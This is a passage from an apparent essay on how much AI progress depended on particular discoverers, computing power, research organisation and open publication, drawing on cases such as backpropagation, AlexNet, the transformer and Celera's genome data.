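Important discoveries are more likely to be made anyway, because more people attempt them. The most popular cluster of proteins in that database attracted almost 50 times as many submissions as the typical one. If each idea had a 10% chance of being found each year, only 12% would remain unfound after twenty years. Clancy concludes that major discoveries are fairly sure to be made by someone, but minor ones are not. The ideas most at risk of being missed are those whose importance people see only afterwards, because few are looking for them.

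The Cold War gives some idea of what happens when two communities can't read each other's work. The mathematician Persi Diaconis had been stuck on a problem for 20 years and had asked everyone in America who might know the answer. When contact with Soviet mathematicians became easy, he found they had done a lot of work on such problems. But American mathematics as a whole did not obviously improve much after the Soviet Union collapsed. Clancy suggests that the most important Soviet ideas may already have reached Americans, or that Americans had found them independently.

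### Discoveries that nobody else was near

In *Examples of highly counterfactual discoveries*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, John Wentworth, who works on the theory of AI alignment, asked readers for results that nobody else was close to finding. He reasoned that a researcher who wants to make a difference should study these instead of discoveries that several people made independently. He suggested Claude Shannon's information theory, Einstein's special relativity, penicillin, and Louis Pasteur's work on germs. The nearest work he knew of before Shannon's was 20 years older and lacked the core ideas.

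One reply argued that special relativity was a poor example of a discovery that depended on one person, quoting Einstein's remark that the theory was "ripe for discovery in 1905". It proposed general relativity as a better example, since the only people who came close to it were following Einstein's work.

Another commenter argued that a lone discovery is hard to verify unless people ignored it for a long time, in which case it probably changed little. Mendel published his pea experiments in 1866, but the botanists who revived them in 1900 had worked out his laws independently, so biology might have been in much the same position without him. The best evidence of a lone discovery would be a lost result that people recognised as a major advance as soon as it turned up. Évariste Galois's work on equations comes fairly close. He died in 1832, the work appeared in 1846, and group theory then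 grew out of it. Another reply in the thread said that nobody had matched his main ideas in between.

Many of the examples proposed in the thread came from memory or from chatbots, so they are candidates to check more than evidence. The thread includes one case about secrecy. Antonie van Leeuwenhoek, the first person to see microbes, never revealed how he made his best lenses, and other people couldn't easily get microscopes as powerful for many years.

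### Working out the wait

Suppose that *n* groups are working independently on a problem, each with the same constant chance of solving it. If each group succeeds at a rate of *h* per year, together they succeed at a rate of *nh*, and the expected wait for the first success is 1/(*nh*) years. With five groups and *h* = 0.1, the expected wait is 1/0.5, or 2 years. If one group had never existed, it would be 1/0.4, or 2.5 years, so the expected delay from losing that group is half a year.

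Now suppose this group got there first. Because the other four groups' chance of solving the problem is constant over time, their past work does not shorten the remaining wait, so on average they would have needed another 2.5 years.

Both answers are right, but they apply at different times. Before the race, the group has a one in five chance of winning. Its absence would delay the discovery by 2.5 years if it was going to win and not at all otherwise, so the expected delay is 0.5 years. Someone deciding whether to fund the group needs this expected figure, while a historian who already knows that the group won needs the full 2.5 years. Any claim about a famous result will therefore suggest a longer delay than the same claim about a typical group.

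Some groups are better than others. Merton thought that a scientific genius does the work of a considerable number of ordinary scientists. If one of the five groups has a rate of 0.4 a year and the others have rates of 0.1, the expected wait for the discovery is 1.25 years with the strong group and 2.5 years without it.

The other assumptions fail too, in both directions:

- **Partial progress.** Real groups do get a head start from past work. Four rivals who were nearly finished would have needed much less than 2.5 years.
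- **Shared ideas.** A new tool or dataset can raise everyone's rate at once. If it raises *h* from 0.1 to 1, the other four groups will be only three months behind the winner. The date then depends much more on whoever made the tool than on whoever won.
- **Lost teaching.** A missing group can't help its rivals. If its absence also cuts the others' rates from 0.1 to 0.08, the expected wait is about 3.1 years instead of 2.5.
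- **Correlated funding.** Five laboratories with one sponsor may all stop when the sponsor loses interest.
- **Replacement.** If a laboratory had never opened, its staff would have worked somewhere else, perhaps on the same problem, and the delay could be close to zero.

Multiple discovery is also limited as evidence in this debate, because it shows what would have happened without one group, while Chollet complains that the whole field became secretive. If secrecy cuts all five groups' rates by a fifth, the wait rises from 2 years to 2.5, just as if one group had disappeared, and no rival is left unaffected to make up for it.

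Small delays also add up when each result depends on the one before. Ten such steps would take 20 years at 2 years each and 25 years at 2.5. That five-year delay would match the low end of Chollet's estimate, but it would take decades to accumulate. Four years of research at the same four-fifths speed would lose less than one year.

### Backpropagation: found early, noticed late

Backpropagation is the method used to calculate how to adjust each parameter of a neural network during training. It starts from the error in the network's output and works backwards through the layers, calculating how much each connection contributed to the error. Without a method like this, training a network with several layers is impractically slow. Control engineers used similar mathematics in the early 1960s, and at least five groups later arrived at backpropagation or something very close to it.

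| Date | Who | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 1970 | Seppo Linnainmaa, Helsinki | Set out the general method in a master's thesis about rounding errors, not neural networks |
| 1974 | Paul Werbos, Harvard | Described it in a doctoral thesis on forecasting, and later applied it to neural networks |
| 1982–85 | David Parker, Stanford and MIT | Reported it as an invention, then wrote a technical report |
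| 1985 | Yann LeCun, Paris | Published a closely related method in French |
| 1986 | David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams | Showed in *Nature* that networks trained this way form useful features of their own |

If Rumelhart's group had never existed, backpropagation would have appeared just as early, because Parker and LeCun had already described it. But the field would have lacked the group's demonstrations and the widely read books Rumelhart edited with James McClelland, so researchers might have taken one to three years longer to become interested.

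There had already been a much longer delay, of twelve years, between Werbos's thesis and the *Nature* paper. Werbos later recalled that in the early 1970s he had suggested a joint paper to Marvin Minsky, one of the leaders of AI at MIT, and that Minsky was not interested. The field overlooked the idea even though nobody was hiding anything and nearly everyone involved was at a university. Merton thought multiple discovery was useful partly because a result is more likely to be noticed when several people announce it.

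### AlexNet: a year or two ahead

Hinton and his students won the 2012 image contest with a network that became known as AlexNet, after Alex Krizhevsky, who built it. Entrants had to recognise a thousand kinds of object in photographs from ImageNet, a labelled collection. All five of AlexNet's guesses were wrong for 15.3% of the photographs, compared with 26.2% for the next best entry. Krizhevsky had trained AlexNet for five or six days on two graphics processing units (GPUs), video-game chips that do many calculations at once.

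Others had already used both the chips and the design. LeCun built convolutional networks, which look for the same small patterns all over an image, at Bell Labs in 1989. A team at Microsoft ran them on GPUs in 2006. In 2009 Andrew Ng's group at Stanford reported that GPUs could train some large networks up to 70 times faster. Dan Cireşan and colleagues, in Jürgen Schmidhuber's group in Switzerland, came closest. In 2011 their convolutional network, trained on GPUs, won a contest for recognising traffic signs, making about half as many mistakes as people did.

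Traffic signs are easier to recognise than ImageNet's much larger and more varied pictures, and the Swiss group had not entered the ImageNet contest. But it had the method and the hardware, LeCun's group at New York University had long experience with such networks, and the contest took place every year. Without AlexNet, a similar result would probably have come one or two years later, in 2013 or 2014.

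ImageNet itself may have been harder to replace. Fei-Fei Li and her colleagues released it in 2009, after paying thousands of people over the internet to label pictures, while most researchers were trying to improve their algorithms instead. Every group that might have replaced Krizhevsky's needed a dataset of about that size to show what its networks could do. In the calculation, Li's team raised every group's *h*, so removing that team might have caused a longer delay than removing the winner.

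### The transformer: close rivals, and an experiment

Before 2017 most neural networks for language were recurrent, meaning they read a text one word at a time and kept a running summary. In 2014 Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio, working in Montreal, added attention to a translation network. Attention lets a network look back over a whole sentence and give more weight to the words that matter at that point. In *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), eight researchers at Google removed the recurrent part and relied on attention to connect the words. The resulting transformer could process all the words of a training text at once, which suited GPUs well.

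Several groups were working on parts of the transformer. In 2016, researchers in Edinburgh used attention within a single text. So did another team at Google, whose small network for comparing sentences had no recurrence. In May 2017, about five weeks before the transformer paper, a team at Facebook published a translation system that also dropped recurrence and combined attention with convolutions. It beat Google's previous translation system and ran much faster. With so many people trying to get rid of recurrence, somebody would probably have found the transformer or a similar design within one or two years. If Google had kept the design to itself, outsiders would probably have waited about as long to get it.

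In *Single Headed Attention RNN* (2019), Stephen Merity tried to find out what the field might have done if the transformer's inventors had never published. He went back to the LSTM, a recurrent network from 1997, and gave it a single attention mechanism, where transformers of the time had dozens or hundreds. He trained it in about a day on one GPU in his flat. He then tested how well it predicted Wikipedia text character by character, scored in bits per character, where lower is better.

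| Model | Parameters | Bits per character |
|---|---|---|
| Merity's LSTM without attention | 51 million | 1.330 |
| The same with one attention mechanism | 52 million | 1.076 |
| Transformer-XL, 12 layers | 41 million | 1.06 |
| Sparse Transformer, 30 layers | 95 million | 0.99 |

So recurrent networks with a little attention could nearly match a transformer of similar size, and Merity asked what would have happened if the field had spent its effort on them. His alternative history still depends partly on the transformer, because he adapted another of its components. He also used only 100 million characters of text, whereas the transformer's great advantage is that it trains efficiently on vast amounts of text. Researchers have since measured how much compute that saves. His experiment makes it plausible that language models would have kept improving in 2018 and 2019 without the transformer,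 but it is little evidence of whether anything like GPT-3 would have been affordable in 2020.

### Did *Perceptrons* hold neural networks back?

The best-known story of an abandoned approach in AI is older than any of these. In the late 1950s the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt built perceptrons, early neural networks with a single layer of adjustable connections, and made large claims about them. In 1969 Minsky and his MIT colleague Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a book of proofs about what such networks cannot do. For example, if each unit receives input from only a small part of a picture, the network can't determine whether a shape is all in one piece. According to the standard account, the book ended funding for neural networks and delayed the field by about fifteen years.

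The sociologist Mikel Olazaran interviewed many of the people involved for *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy* (1996), and his account is more complicated than the official one. Before Minsky and Papert published *Perceptrons* in 1969, researchers already knew that single-layer networks were weak but did not know how to train deeper ones, and some had given up. Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford had turned to signal processing, and a group at the Stanford Research Institute had moved towards symbolic AI, which applies logical rules to symbols. Minsky and Papert's proofs did not cover deeper networks, and they offered only an "intuitive judgment" that extending perceptrons to more layers would be "sterile". Olazaran argues that people came to read the book as a general refutation because symbolic AI was winning the competition for money and prestige.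 Even so, some researchers continued to work on neural networks, including Stephen Grossberg in the United States and Kunihiko Fukushima in Japan.

The book was therefore probably more a symptom than a cause. The dominance of one funding agency had a bigger influence. According to the historian Thomas Haigh's *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*, in Communications of the ACM, ARPA reportedly spent more on AI in the 1960s than the rest of the world put together, mostly at MIT and Stanford and without formal competitive review. The founders of the three leading laboratories all preferred symbolic methods. AI was not short of people afterwards, as membership of its main American society grew from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 in 1978. If several agencies with different preferences had funded the field, more of those people might have worked on neural networks, and somebody might have taken up Werbos's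 thesis in the 1970s.

Researchers would still have had 1970s computers. Training AlexNet took roughly 5 × 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations. The CDC 7600, the fastest computer of 1969, performed about ten million a second in practice, so it would have needed some 1,600 years. Even the Cray-1 of 1976 would have taken about a century at its top speed. More enthusiasm might have led to special-purpose machines like the one Rosenblatt had built, but training AlexNet in a week would have required a machine about 100,000 times faster than the CDC 7600. There also weren't millions of digital photographs to train on.

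Smaller networks could have been trained earlier. In 1989 LeCun's team at Bell Labs trained a network to read handwritten digits from American envelopes, using about 7,300 images and three days on an ordinary workstation. The CDC 7600, a supercomputer available in the early 1970s, was several times faster, so a laboratory that could afford one and had backpropagation could have trained a similar network in about a day. A field more open to neural networks could plausibly have had digit readers, and some of the theory of deep networks, ten or fifteen years sooner. AlexNet could not have come much before the late 2000s, when GPUs made the amount of calculation it needed cheap.

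## How much of AI's progress came from computing power?

AlexNet could not have been built until calculation became cheap enough, and the same may be true of much else in AI. Since the 1960s the number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years, a trend known as Moore's law, and the price of a calculation has fallen at roughly the same rate. For most of that time, chip makers' customers had no interest in AI. If AI advanced mainly because calculation became cheaper, it would have advanced at about the same pace whoever employed its researchers and whether they published their work or hid it. Organising the researchers differently could have mattered a great deal if their work was the main cause of progress.

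### A formula for fifty years of research

Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, tried to separate the two with a production function:

> Y = A × K^0.2 × L^0.8

Y is a year's research output, K is the stock of computing power, L is the number of researchers, and A is productivity, which covers everything else that affects output. The exponents mean that raising K by 1% raises Y by about 0.2%, and raising L by 1% raises Y by about 0.8%.

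Douglas and Verstyuk took the exponents from national accounts rather than fitting them to the history of AI. They relied on a standard argument in economics. A manager who wants the most research for a fixed budget will move money between computers and staff until an extra dollar buys the same amount of research either way. With a formula of this kind, that happens when each input's share of the spending equals its exponent. In 2017, employees' pay made up about 80% of the value added by American firms in scientific research and development, so Douglas and Verstyuk gave researchers an exponent of 0.8 and computing the remaining 0.2.

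For K, they converted American spending on computers into calculations per second at each year's prices and deducted an amount for ageing machines. For L, they used the number of Americans working as computer scientists or systems analysts. They compared the formula's predictions with counts of AI papers and patents, the ratings of chess programs, a language test, an image test, and an index they built from 8,858 benchmark tasks.

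Papers and patents doubled about every ten years, while computing power doubled about every two. The formula's exponent of 0.2 on computing power explains the difference, because five doublings in ten years multiply computing power by 32, and 32^0.2 is 2. Douglas and Verstyuk conclude that Moore's law was the dominant factor in AI's progress. However, their calculation leaves no growth to attribute to the increasing number of researchers, and papers and patents grew somewhat more slowly than the formula predicts. Even so, the formula stays reasonably close to real output over five decades.

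Any effect of organisation would appear in A. K and L count all American computers and computer scientists, whatever they were working on, so if funders abandoned AI and its researchers moved to other subjects, K and L would stay the same and A would fall. Yet Douglas and Verstyuk remark in a footnote that the "AI winters", roughly 1974 to 1980 and 1987 to 2000, when money and enthusiasm for AI were scarce, do not stand out from the trend. If large swings in funding had no visible effect, it is hard to believe that a change in publishing habits would have had a big one.

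But Douglas and Verstyuk have only one figure per decade before 2000, which could easily hide a slump that lasted from 1974 to 1980. The first winter may also have been mild, since membership of the main American AI society nearly tripled during the 1970s. And the formula cannot show whether AI was badly organised all along. Douglas and Verstyuk set A to whatever average value fits each measure best, so fifty years of poor organisation would fit as well as fifty years of good organisation, with a lower A. The fit is evidence that A did not change much, but it does not show that nobody could have raised it.

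### Half the computers, or half the researchers

According to the formula, if AI had always had half as much compute and everything else had stayed the same, output would have been 13% lower (0.5^0.2 ≈ 0.87). With half the researchers instead, it would have been 43% lower (0.5^0.8 ≈ 0.57). Halving compute would therefore have delayed output by a fifth of the time it takes to double, and halving the researchers would have delayed it by four-fifths of that time.

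| | Output lost | Delay if output doubles every 10 years (papers and patents) | Delay if it doubles every 2.5 to 3 years (benchmarks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the compute | 13% | 2 years | 0.5 to 0.6 years |
| Half the researchers | 43% | 8 years | 2 to 2.4 years |

Compute drove most of the growth because it doubled far more often than the number of researchers did, even though each doubling added little. AI would have gained much more from twice as many researchers than from twice as many computers.

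The same calculation works for a change in organisation. If output doubles every ten years, A would have to be 29% lower to leave AI five years behind where it could have been. Measured by the benchmarks, output doubles much faster, so A would have to be about 70 to 75% lower. Someone who says that secrecy set benchmark progress back five years is therefore saying that it wasted most of the research. Chollet might accept that, because he thinks most of the research went in the wrong direction, but he would not use those benchmarks to measure the loss.

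These delays depend on some shaky assumptions. The formula treats AI's share of all computing as constant, but it wasn't. Nvidia makes most of the GPUs that AI runs on, and its revenue equalled 1% of American investment in computers in 2001, 3% in 2010 and 18% in 2022. Douglas and Verstyuk point this out, and think a faster-growing K would bring the formula closer to the benchmarks but further from the number of papers. Counting papers is also a crude way to measure progress, because it gives the transformer paper the same weight as a paper that had no influence.

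The exponents are the bigger problem. They come from a single year and from an industry that includes a lot of research with no connection to AI. Frontier labs spend very differently. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that researchers' pay made up only about a third of the cost of training models. If the rest went on compute, the exponents become roughly two-thirds for compute and one-third for researchers. Halving compute then reduces output by 37% and halving the number of researchers reduces it by 21%, so compute now matters more than researchers, reversing the earlier result. The original exponents may suit the 1980s, when a researcher with a workstation could do nearly anything the field could do, but they probably understate the importance of compute today.

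### Where the better methods came from

Researchers also find methods that need less compute to do the same job. A method's compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which it cuts the compute needed. If a new design reaches the old design's score with a tenth of the compute, the gain is 10. In 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues analysed hundreds of past language models and estimated that improvements between 2012 and 2023 gave a combined gain of about 22,000, with the compute needed for a given performance halving every eight months. This seems to show that researchers steadily produced good ideas, and a better-organised field might have produced them faster.

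In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for those ideas, first by running ablation experiments on a small modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters. They replaced one component at a time with an older version and measured how much more compute the network needed to predict text equally well. Most of the newer components gave small gains. A newer rule for how each unit responds to its inputs reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.17, and different schedules for slowing down the adjustments during training reduced it by a factor of less than 1.05. The largest gains, such as the one from a better method of adjusting the parameters, were just under a factor of 2.

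They also compared the modern transformer with an LSTM, the older recurrent design that Merity had revived. All the changes together gave a 7.9-fold gain. Multiplying the separate gains would have predicted more than twice as much, because old and new parts often work badly together. They compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, which might then run worse than a Model T. They also included estimates from other papers for three things they hadn't tested: a factor of 2 for networks that use only some of their parameters at a time, 3 for better training data, and 1.6 for better ways of cutting text into pieces. Multiplied together, these gains come to about 76, far short of 22,000.

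The missing gains seem to come from scale. Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers of many sizes and plotted how the error in predicting text fell as compute grew. The error fell faster for transformers, so the advantage of switching to them grows with the amount of compute used. They extended the curves to 1.3 × 10²² operations, about the size of the largest training runs of 2023 according to the trend they used. At that size, switching from the LSTM to the transformer increased compute efficiency by a factor of 352.

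A second change also mattered more at larger scales. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI published a rule for dividing compute between a bigger network and more training text, and most laboratories followed it. In 2022, a team at DeepMind showed that the rule made networks too big and gave them too little text. Correcting the balance, in a model called Chinchilla, gave a further factor of 3.7. All the other changes together gave a factor of 2.6, bringing the total to about 3,360. That is 11.7 doublings, of which the two changes that depend on scale account for 10.4, or 88%.

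If this is right, most of the progress that seemed to come from a stream of ideas came from one new design and one corrected rule, which became more useful every year as computers got bigger. Gundlach and colleagues show that measured progress can depend on the baseline. A series of ever larger transformers improves by about 63% a year in compute-equivalent terms when compared with an LSTM, but doesn't improve at all when compared with an ordinary transformer. A change in organisation that sped up ordinary research by a third would have affected only the small part of the total that came from many minor improvements. Changing when the transformer was found would have mattered much more, but rivals were probably within a year or two of finding it.

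The numbers are very uncertain. The first version of the paper, in November 2025, gave a total gain of 6,930, about twice the revised figure. If the difference between the slopes of the two curves is 25% smaller or larger than measured, the total could be anywhere from 485 to 35,860, and a less favourable version of the same check gives a range from 17 to over 2 million. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter essay giving Ho's personal view, calls the extrapolation heroic because it extends about five orders of magnitude beyond the experiments. The comparison may also be unfair to the LSTM, because people spent years learning how to train large transformers well and hardly anyone has done the same for large LSTMs.

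Ho's own estimate from 2024 is no more certain. Its central figure is improvement by a factor of 3 a year, but with later data the range runs from 1.5 to 64. Ho now guesses a factor of 10 a year when all kinds of training are included, with an 80% chance that it is between 2 and 50, and suspects that much of the improvement came from better data.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested that suspicion at a small scale. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published design and a public collection of training text, then trained models on different combinations of the two. Switching from the 2019 text to the 2025 text gave a gain of 12.0, while the same switch in designs gave 3.7. They think the main contribution of the work on designs was to make huge training runs possible, since long runs on many chips fail in many ways. This makes it hard to credit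 compute and ideas separately, because a field with today's chips and the methods of 2012 could not have put most of the chips to good use.

### Would a poorer field have noticed the transformer?

If AI had remained modestly funded after 2012, some useful ideas would have looked like a waste of time. Gundlach and colleagues warn that a change whose benefits grow with scale may look unimportant in small experiments, so a field short of compute may neither discover nor exploit such changes. One of Ho's examples is training a model to reason at length before it answers, which probably would have achieved little with a model the size of GPT-2 but became very important for much larger ones.

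The transformer was probably easier to spot. Gundlach and colleagues found a 7.9-fold gain at about 10¹⁵ operations, one five-hundredth of what AlexNet had needed. Some of that gain came from refinements made after 2017, so the original transformer would have had a smaller lead, but cutting a week's training to two or three days would still matter to anyone with a single GPU. Google's team trained its largest translation model in three and a half days on eight GPUs, which a well-equipped university department could have managed.

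A poorer field would therefore probably have adopted the transformer for translation and other practical tasks. It would have had much less reason to expect that a very large one, trained on a good part of the internet, would be able to write essays and computer programs. To learn that the advantage keeps growing, somebody has to train networks of many sizes, including some expensive ones. Merity's LSTM with attention had nearly matched a transformer of its own size, so without those experiments both designs might have kept their supporters for years. (The transformer also happened to suit GPUs, and the hardware that researchers own affects which ideas look good to them.)

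### What later ideas would have added in 1989

In a small experiment in 2022, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, tested how much modern ideas would improve an old network. He rebuilt the one that LeCun's team had trained in 1989 to read handwritten digits. The original images are probably lost, so he used the same number of images from a later collection, shrunk to the same size. Training had taken three days in 1989 and took 90 seconds on his laptop. He then added ideas from the following 33 years one at a time, while keeping the network about the same size.

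| Version | Digits misread |
|---|---|
| LeCun's team, 1989 | 5.0% |
| Karpathy's reconstruction | 4.1% |
| With a modern way of scoring errors | 4.4% |
| And a modern method of adjusting the parameters | 3.6% |
| And copies of the images shifted by a pixel | 2.2% |
| And random switching-off of units during training, with simpler units | 1.6% |
| The 1989 methods with seven times as many images | 2.7% |
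| All the modern methods with seven times as many images | 1.25% |

Ideas from the following 33 years removed about 60% of the errors. They also made training almost four times as long, so it would have taken nearly twelve days in 1989. Karpathy then ran out of easy improvements. He tried a tiny transformer, which did worse. He also found that many well-known later ideas help only in much larger networks, so he would have needed a bigger computer to go much further.

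This is probably close to the most that better ideas could have done for LeCun's team with the computers they had. It may even be a little generous, because Karpathy knew which ideas had worked and could watch the test score while he chose among them. A machine that made 60% fewer mistakes would certainly have been more useful to a post office, but it would still only have read digits. The improvement in the row with more images needed no new ideas. Collecting and labelling another 43,000 digits would have removed about a third of the errors, and any funder willing to pay for the labour could have arranged it.

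### Can more researchers make up for less compute?

A slower or more academic field would probably have had less compute, but it might have made up for this with more people or more careful thought. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution. If researchers' wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, and laboratories respond by using 2% more compute per researcher, the elasticity is 2. Inputs with an elasticity above 1 are good substitutes, while those with an elasticity of 0 work only in fixed proportions, like drivers and buses. Douglas and Verstyuk assume an elasticity of 1 in their formula.

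In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate how easily compute and researchers can replace each other, using figures for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They got two opposite answers. As compute became much cheaper relative to wages, the laboratories responded by using far more of it per employee. Taken at face value, this gives an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, which means compute and researchers replace each other easily.

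In their second model, researchers need experiments close to the size of the best current models, rather than compute as such. Those experiments became more expensive because the models grew faster than the price of compute fell. Laboratories still spent a growing share of their money on them, as they would if the experiments were essential. The estimated elasticity in this version is −0.10. A negative elasticity makes no sense in the theory, but the estimate is not statistically different from zero.

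The two models give very different results for a field with few resources. Suppose compute and researchers start out equally important, and the field then loses nine-tenths of its compute (or, in the second model, nine-tenths of its large experiments).

| Elasticity of substitution | Research effort left | Researchers needed to make up the loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 46% | 2.5 times as many |
| 1 | 32% | 10 times as many |
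| 0 | 10% | No number would be enough |

In one respect, the second model supports the case for a slower field. In that model, the number of large experiments a laboratory can run depends on its research compute divided by the size of its biggest model. A field that built models a tenth of the size, with a tenth of the compute, could therefore run just as many experiments at the frontier. On this view, research is so expensive because laboratories are racing to train bigger models.

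Neither number deserves much weight. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 yearly observations. They also assumed that every laboratory always spent a third as much compute on research as on training its models, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, cite another estimate for the same company and year, in which experiments used 90% of the research and development compute and final training runs used 10%. That is nine times as much rather than a third, though the two estimates may define research differently. Cunningham and colleagues call the earlier results inconclusive.

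Doubling the number of researchers in a field rarely doubles its output. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives two reasons. One is duplicated effort, which economists call "stepping on toes". People who work at the same time often do the same thing, and if progress rises only with the square root of effort, four times as many researchers make it just twice as fast. Laboratories that hide their results from each other presumably duplicate more work, so the way research is organised could directly affect the amount of duplication.

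The other effect is that ideas become harder to find, because each can be found only once and people usually find the easy ones first. Tadepalli's examples are removing repeated text from training data and correcting the balance between the size of a network and the amount of data it is trained on. A laboratory that has already done both must work harder for its next improvement. This limits how far a slow field can fall behind, because it still has easy ideas left to find while the fast field is working on hard ones.

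Cunningham and colleagues give rough numbers for how the two effects combine. They assume that research effort at the leading companies and the efficiency of methods have both recently tripled every year. In the long run, then, doubling the effort doubles the efficiency. A field that always made half the effort would eventually have methods half as efficient, which is a delay of about seven and a half months when efficiency triples every year. The delay is roughly the time it takes for effort to double, so it is much shorter than the eight years in the earlier table because effort is growing so much faster now. If Gundlach and colleagues are right that much of the growth in efficiency came from larger training runs and not from research, the delay would be shorter still.

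### Somebody had to buy the computers

The argument so far treats the amount of compute as outside a field's control. One could object that it also depends on how the field is organised, but this objection is weak for the decades before about 2010. According to Jaime Sevilla and colleagues, whose figures Douglas and Verstyuk quote, the compute used to train leading models doubled every 18 months from 1952 to 2010, only slightly faster than Moore's law.

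After 2010, the computing power used to train leading AI systems doubled every six months, which cheaper chips cannot explain. GPT-3, in 2020, took about 3 × 10²³ operations to train, roughly 600,000 times as many as AlexNet in 2012, or about 19 doublings. Moore's law accounts for four of them. The other 15 came from people choosing to buy more chips, run them for longer and use types better suited to neural networks. At the old rate of a doubling every 18 months, a training run as big as GPT-3's would not have happened until about 2041.

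That date is not a forecast of what an academic field would have done, because AlexNet's success would have attracted money under almost any arrangement, a government can build one very large machine without waiting for a trend, and better methods would have reduced the compute needed. Whether universities or public programmes could have paid depends on their budgets. But the figure shows how much of the compute behind today's models came from people's decisions.

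Companies also had a way to keep buying compute. Cunningham and colleagues describe a loop in which better models bring in more money, which buys more compute, which produces better models. So far, most of the money has come from investors who expect large profits rather than from revenue. If Hassabis had kept AI in the laboratory for another ten years, it would have earned little and done little to excite investors. The extra care and the smaller budget would therefore both have slowed progress.

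The companies' spending brought forward training runs that the field could have afforded later, because compute keeps getting cheaper. If its price halves every two years, a field that waits ten years pays about a thirtieth as much for the same amount. The companies also can't keep bringing training runs forward indefinitely. As Douglas and Verstyuk point out, AI's share of the world's computing cannot rise above 100%, and once it stops rising, compute for AI can grow only as fast as computing in general.

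## Does publishing results openly speed a field up?

If publishing results openly speeds a field up, it does so mostly by helping the same people and machines achieve more, since openness would not have given AI researchers more computers. Other groups don't have to rediscover a published method or repeat a published failure. Outsiders may also catch mistakes, or take a result in a direction its authors hadn't considered.

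But secrecy can help pay for research. If a company spends a hundred million dollars training a model and then gives it away, its competitors can use it too. *Open Sourcing GPTs* (Habibi, 2025) models a company's choice between publishing a model's weights and keeping them private. If the company publishes them, outsiders improve the model for free, and it can use those improvements in its own products. Keeping them private lets it sell access immediately. In Habibi's analysis, a small firm with few products to improve prefers to sell access, and a firm that controlled nearly every use of the technology would hardly need outside help. Firms in between gain the most from sharing. Habibi puts even companies as large as Meta in this group, because language models have so many uses.

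Habibi's data on 86 language models fit this fairly well. Developers were 10 or 11 percentage points less likely to release a model's weights for every 10 points by which it beat the best open model on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects. Companies released models less often than other developers did, but Google, Meta and Microsoft were about 21 percentage points more likely to release a model than other companies were. These are only correlations, but they suggest that firms tend to share models that are not far ahead and keep private the ones outsiders could learn most from.

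Competing firms sometimes shared what they knew long before software existed. In the nineteenth century, ironmakers in the Cleveland district of northern England freely told each other how they had improved their blast furnaces. Economists call this collective invention, and Habibi notes that it usually involved smaller firms with little money for research. Frontier labs are larger and have much more to spend on research.

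### Genes under contract

Some of the best evidence on the harm done by restrictions on sharing results comes from the race to sequence the human genome. The public Human Genome Project began in 1990 and planned to finish by 2005. In 1998 a new firm, Celera, announced it would finish in three years. Celera published an incomplete draft in 2001 and stopped there, while the public project continued and by 2003 had sequenced every gene in Celera's draft.

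Laboratories in the public project had to put their data online within 24 hours. Celera let anyone look at its data and let academics use them for non-commercial research. But nobody could pass the data on, and anyone who wanted to develop a product had to negotiate a licence. Drug companies reportedly paid $5 million to $15 million a year for access, although they knew that everything would be free by 2003.

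About 6% of genes (1,682) were under Celera's contracts for up to two years, while the others were free for anyone to use. Williams (2010), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, compared the two groups. By 2009, scientists had published an average of 1.2 papers on each Celera gene, compared with 2.1 on each of the other genes first read in 2001. About 3% of the Celera genes had led to a diagnostic test, compared with 5.4% of the others.

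Those gaps exaggerate the harm. The public project had deliberately targeted genes of known medical importance, such as the one behind Huntington's disease, so Celera's genes were already less promising. When Williams adjusted for how much scientists had written about each gene before 2001, the gaps shrank. She also followed the same genes over time and found that research on them increased once they became free.

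Her most convincing test used only Celera's genes. The public project sequenced 1,047 of them in 2002 and the remaining 635 in 2003, freeing them from Celera's contracts. Earlier interest in a gene did not predict which year it was freed. The two groups soon attracted similar numbers of new papers each year, but the genes freed in 2003 were still less likely to have a known link to a disease or other trait at the end of her data. Her results are consistent with each extra year under contract causing a year of lost research that nobody made up later. Overall, she estimates that Celera's contracts reduced later research and product development by 20 to 30%.

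That estimate leaves out one of the main arguments for letting companies profit. After Celera appeared, the public project moved its finishing date from 2005 to 2003, and many observers thought competition was the reason. If they were right, the hope of profit may have brought some 28,000 genes forward by as much as two years, while holding up 6% of them for a year or two. That looks worthwhile, but Williams points out that paying Celera a lump sum to put its data in the public domain may have been better still.

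### Why gene patents did less harm

Nine years later, Williams studied genes again and got a different answer: gene patents seemed to have, on average, no important effect on later work. In *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?*, Sampat and Williams (2019) matched the gene sequences claimed in American patent applications with later research and commercial investment. Patented genes had seemed more valuable even before they were patented, so simply comparing them with other genes would have been misleading. Sampat and Williams therefore compared successful applications with unsuccessful ones. They also used the fact that some patent examiners are stricter than others, so an application's success depends partly on luck. Both methods pointed to the same result.

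The two results are compatible because a patent and a Celera contract restrict different things. An inventor has to publish an invention to patent it. Anyone can then read it, copy the sequence into a public database and plan further work, and patent holders seldom sue academics over basic research. Celera's users had to accept its terms before they could see the data, and they could not add the data to the shared databases that geneticists use. A company with an idea for a test also had to negotiate with Celera, often after it had spent money on the idea and was in a weak position to bargain.

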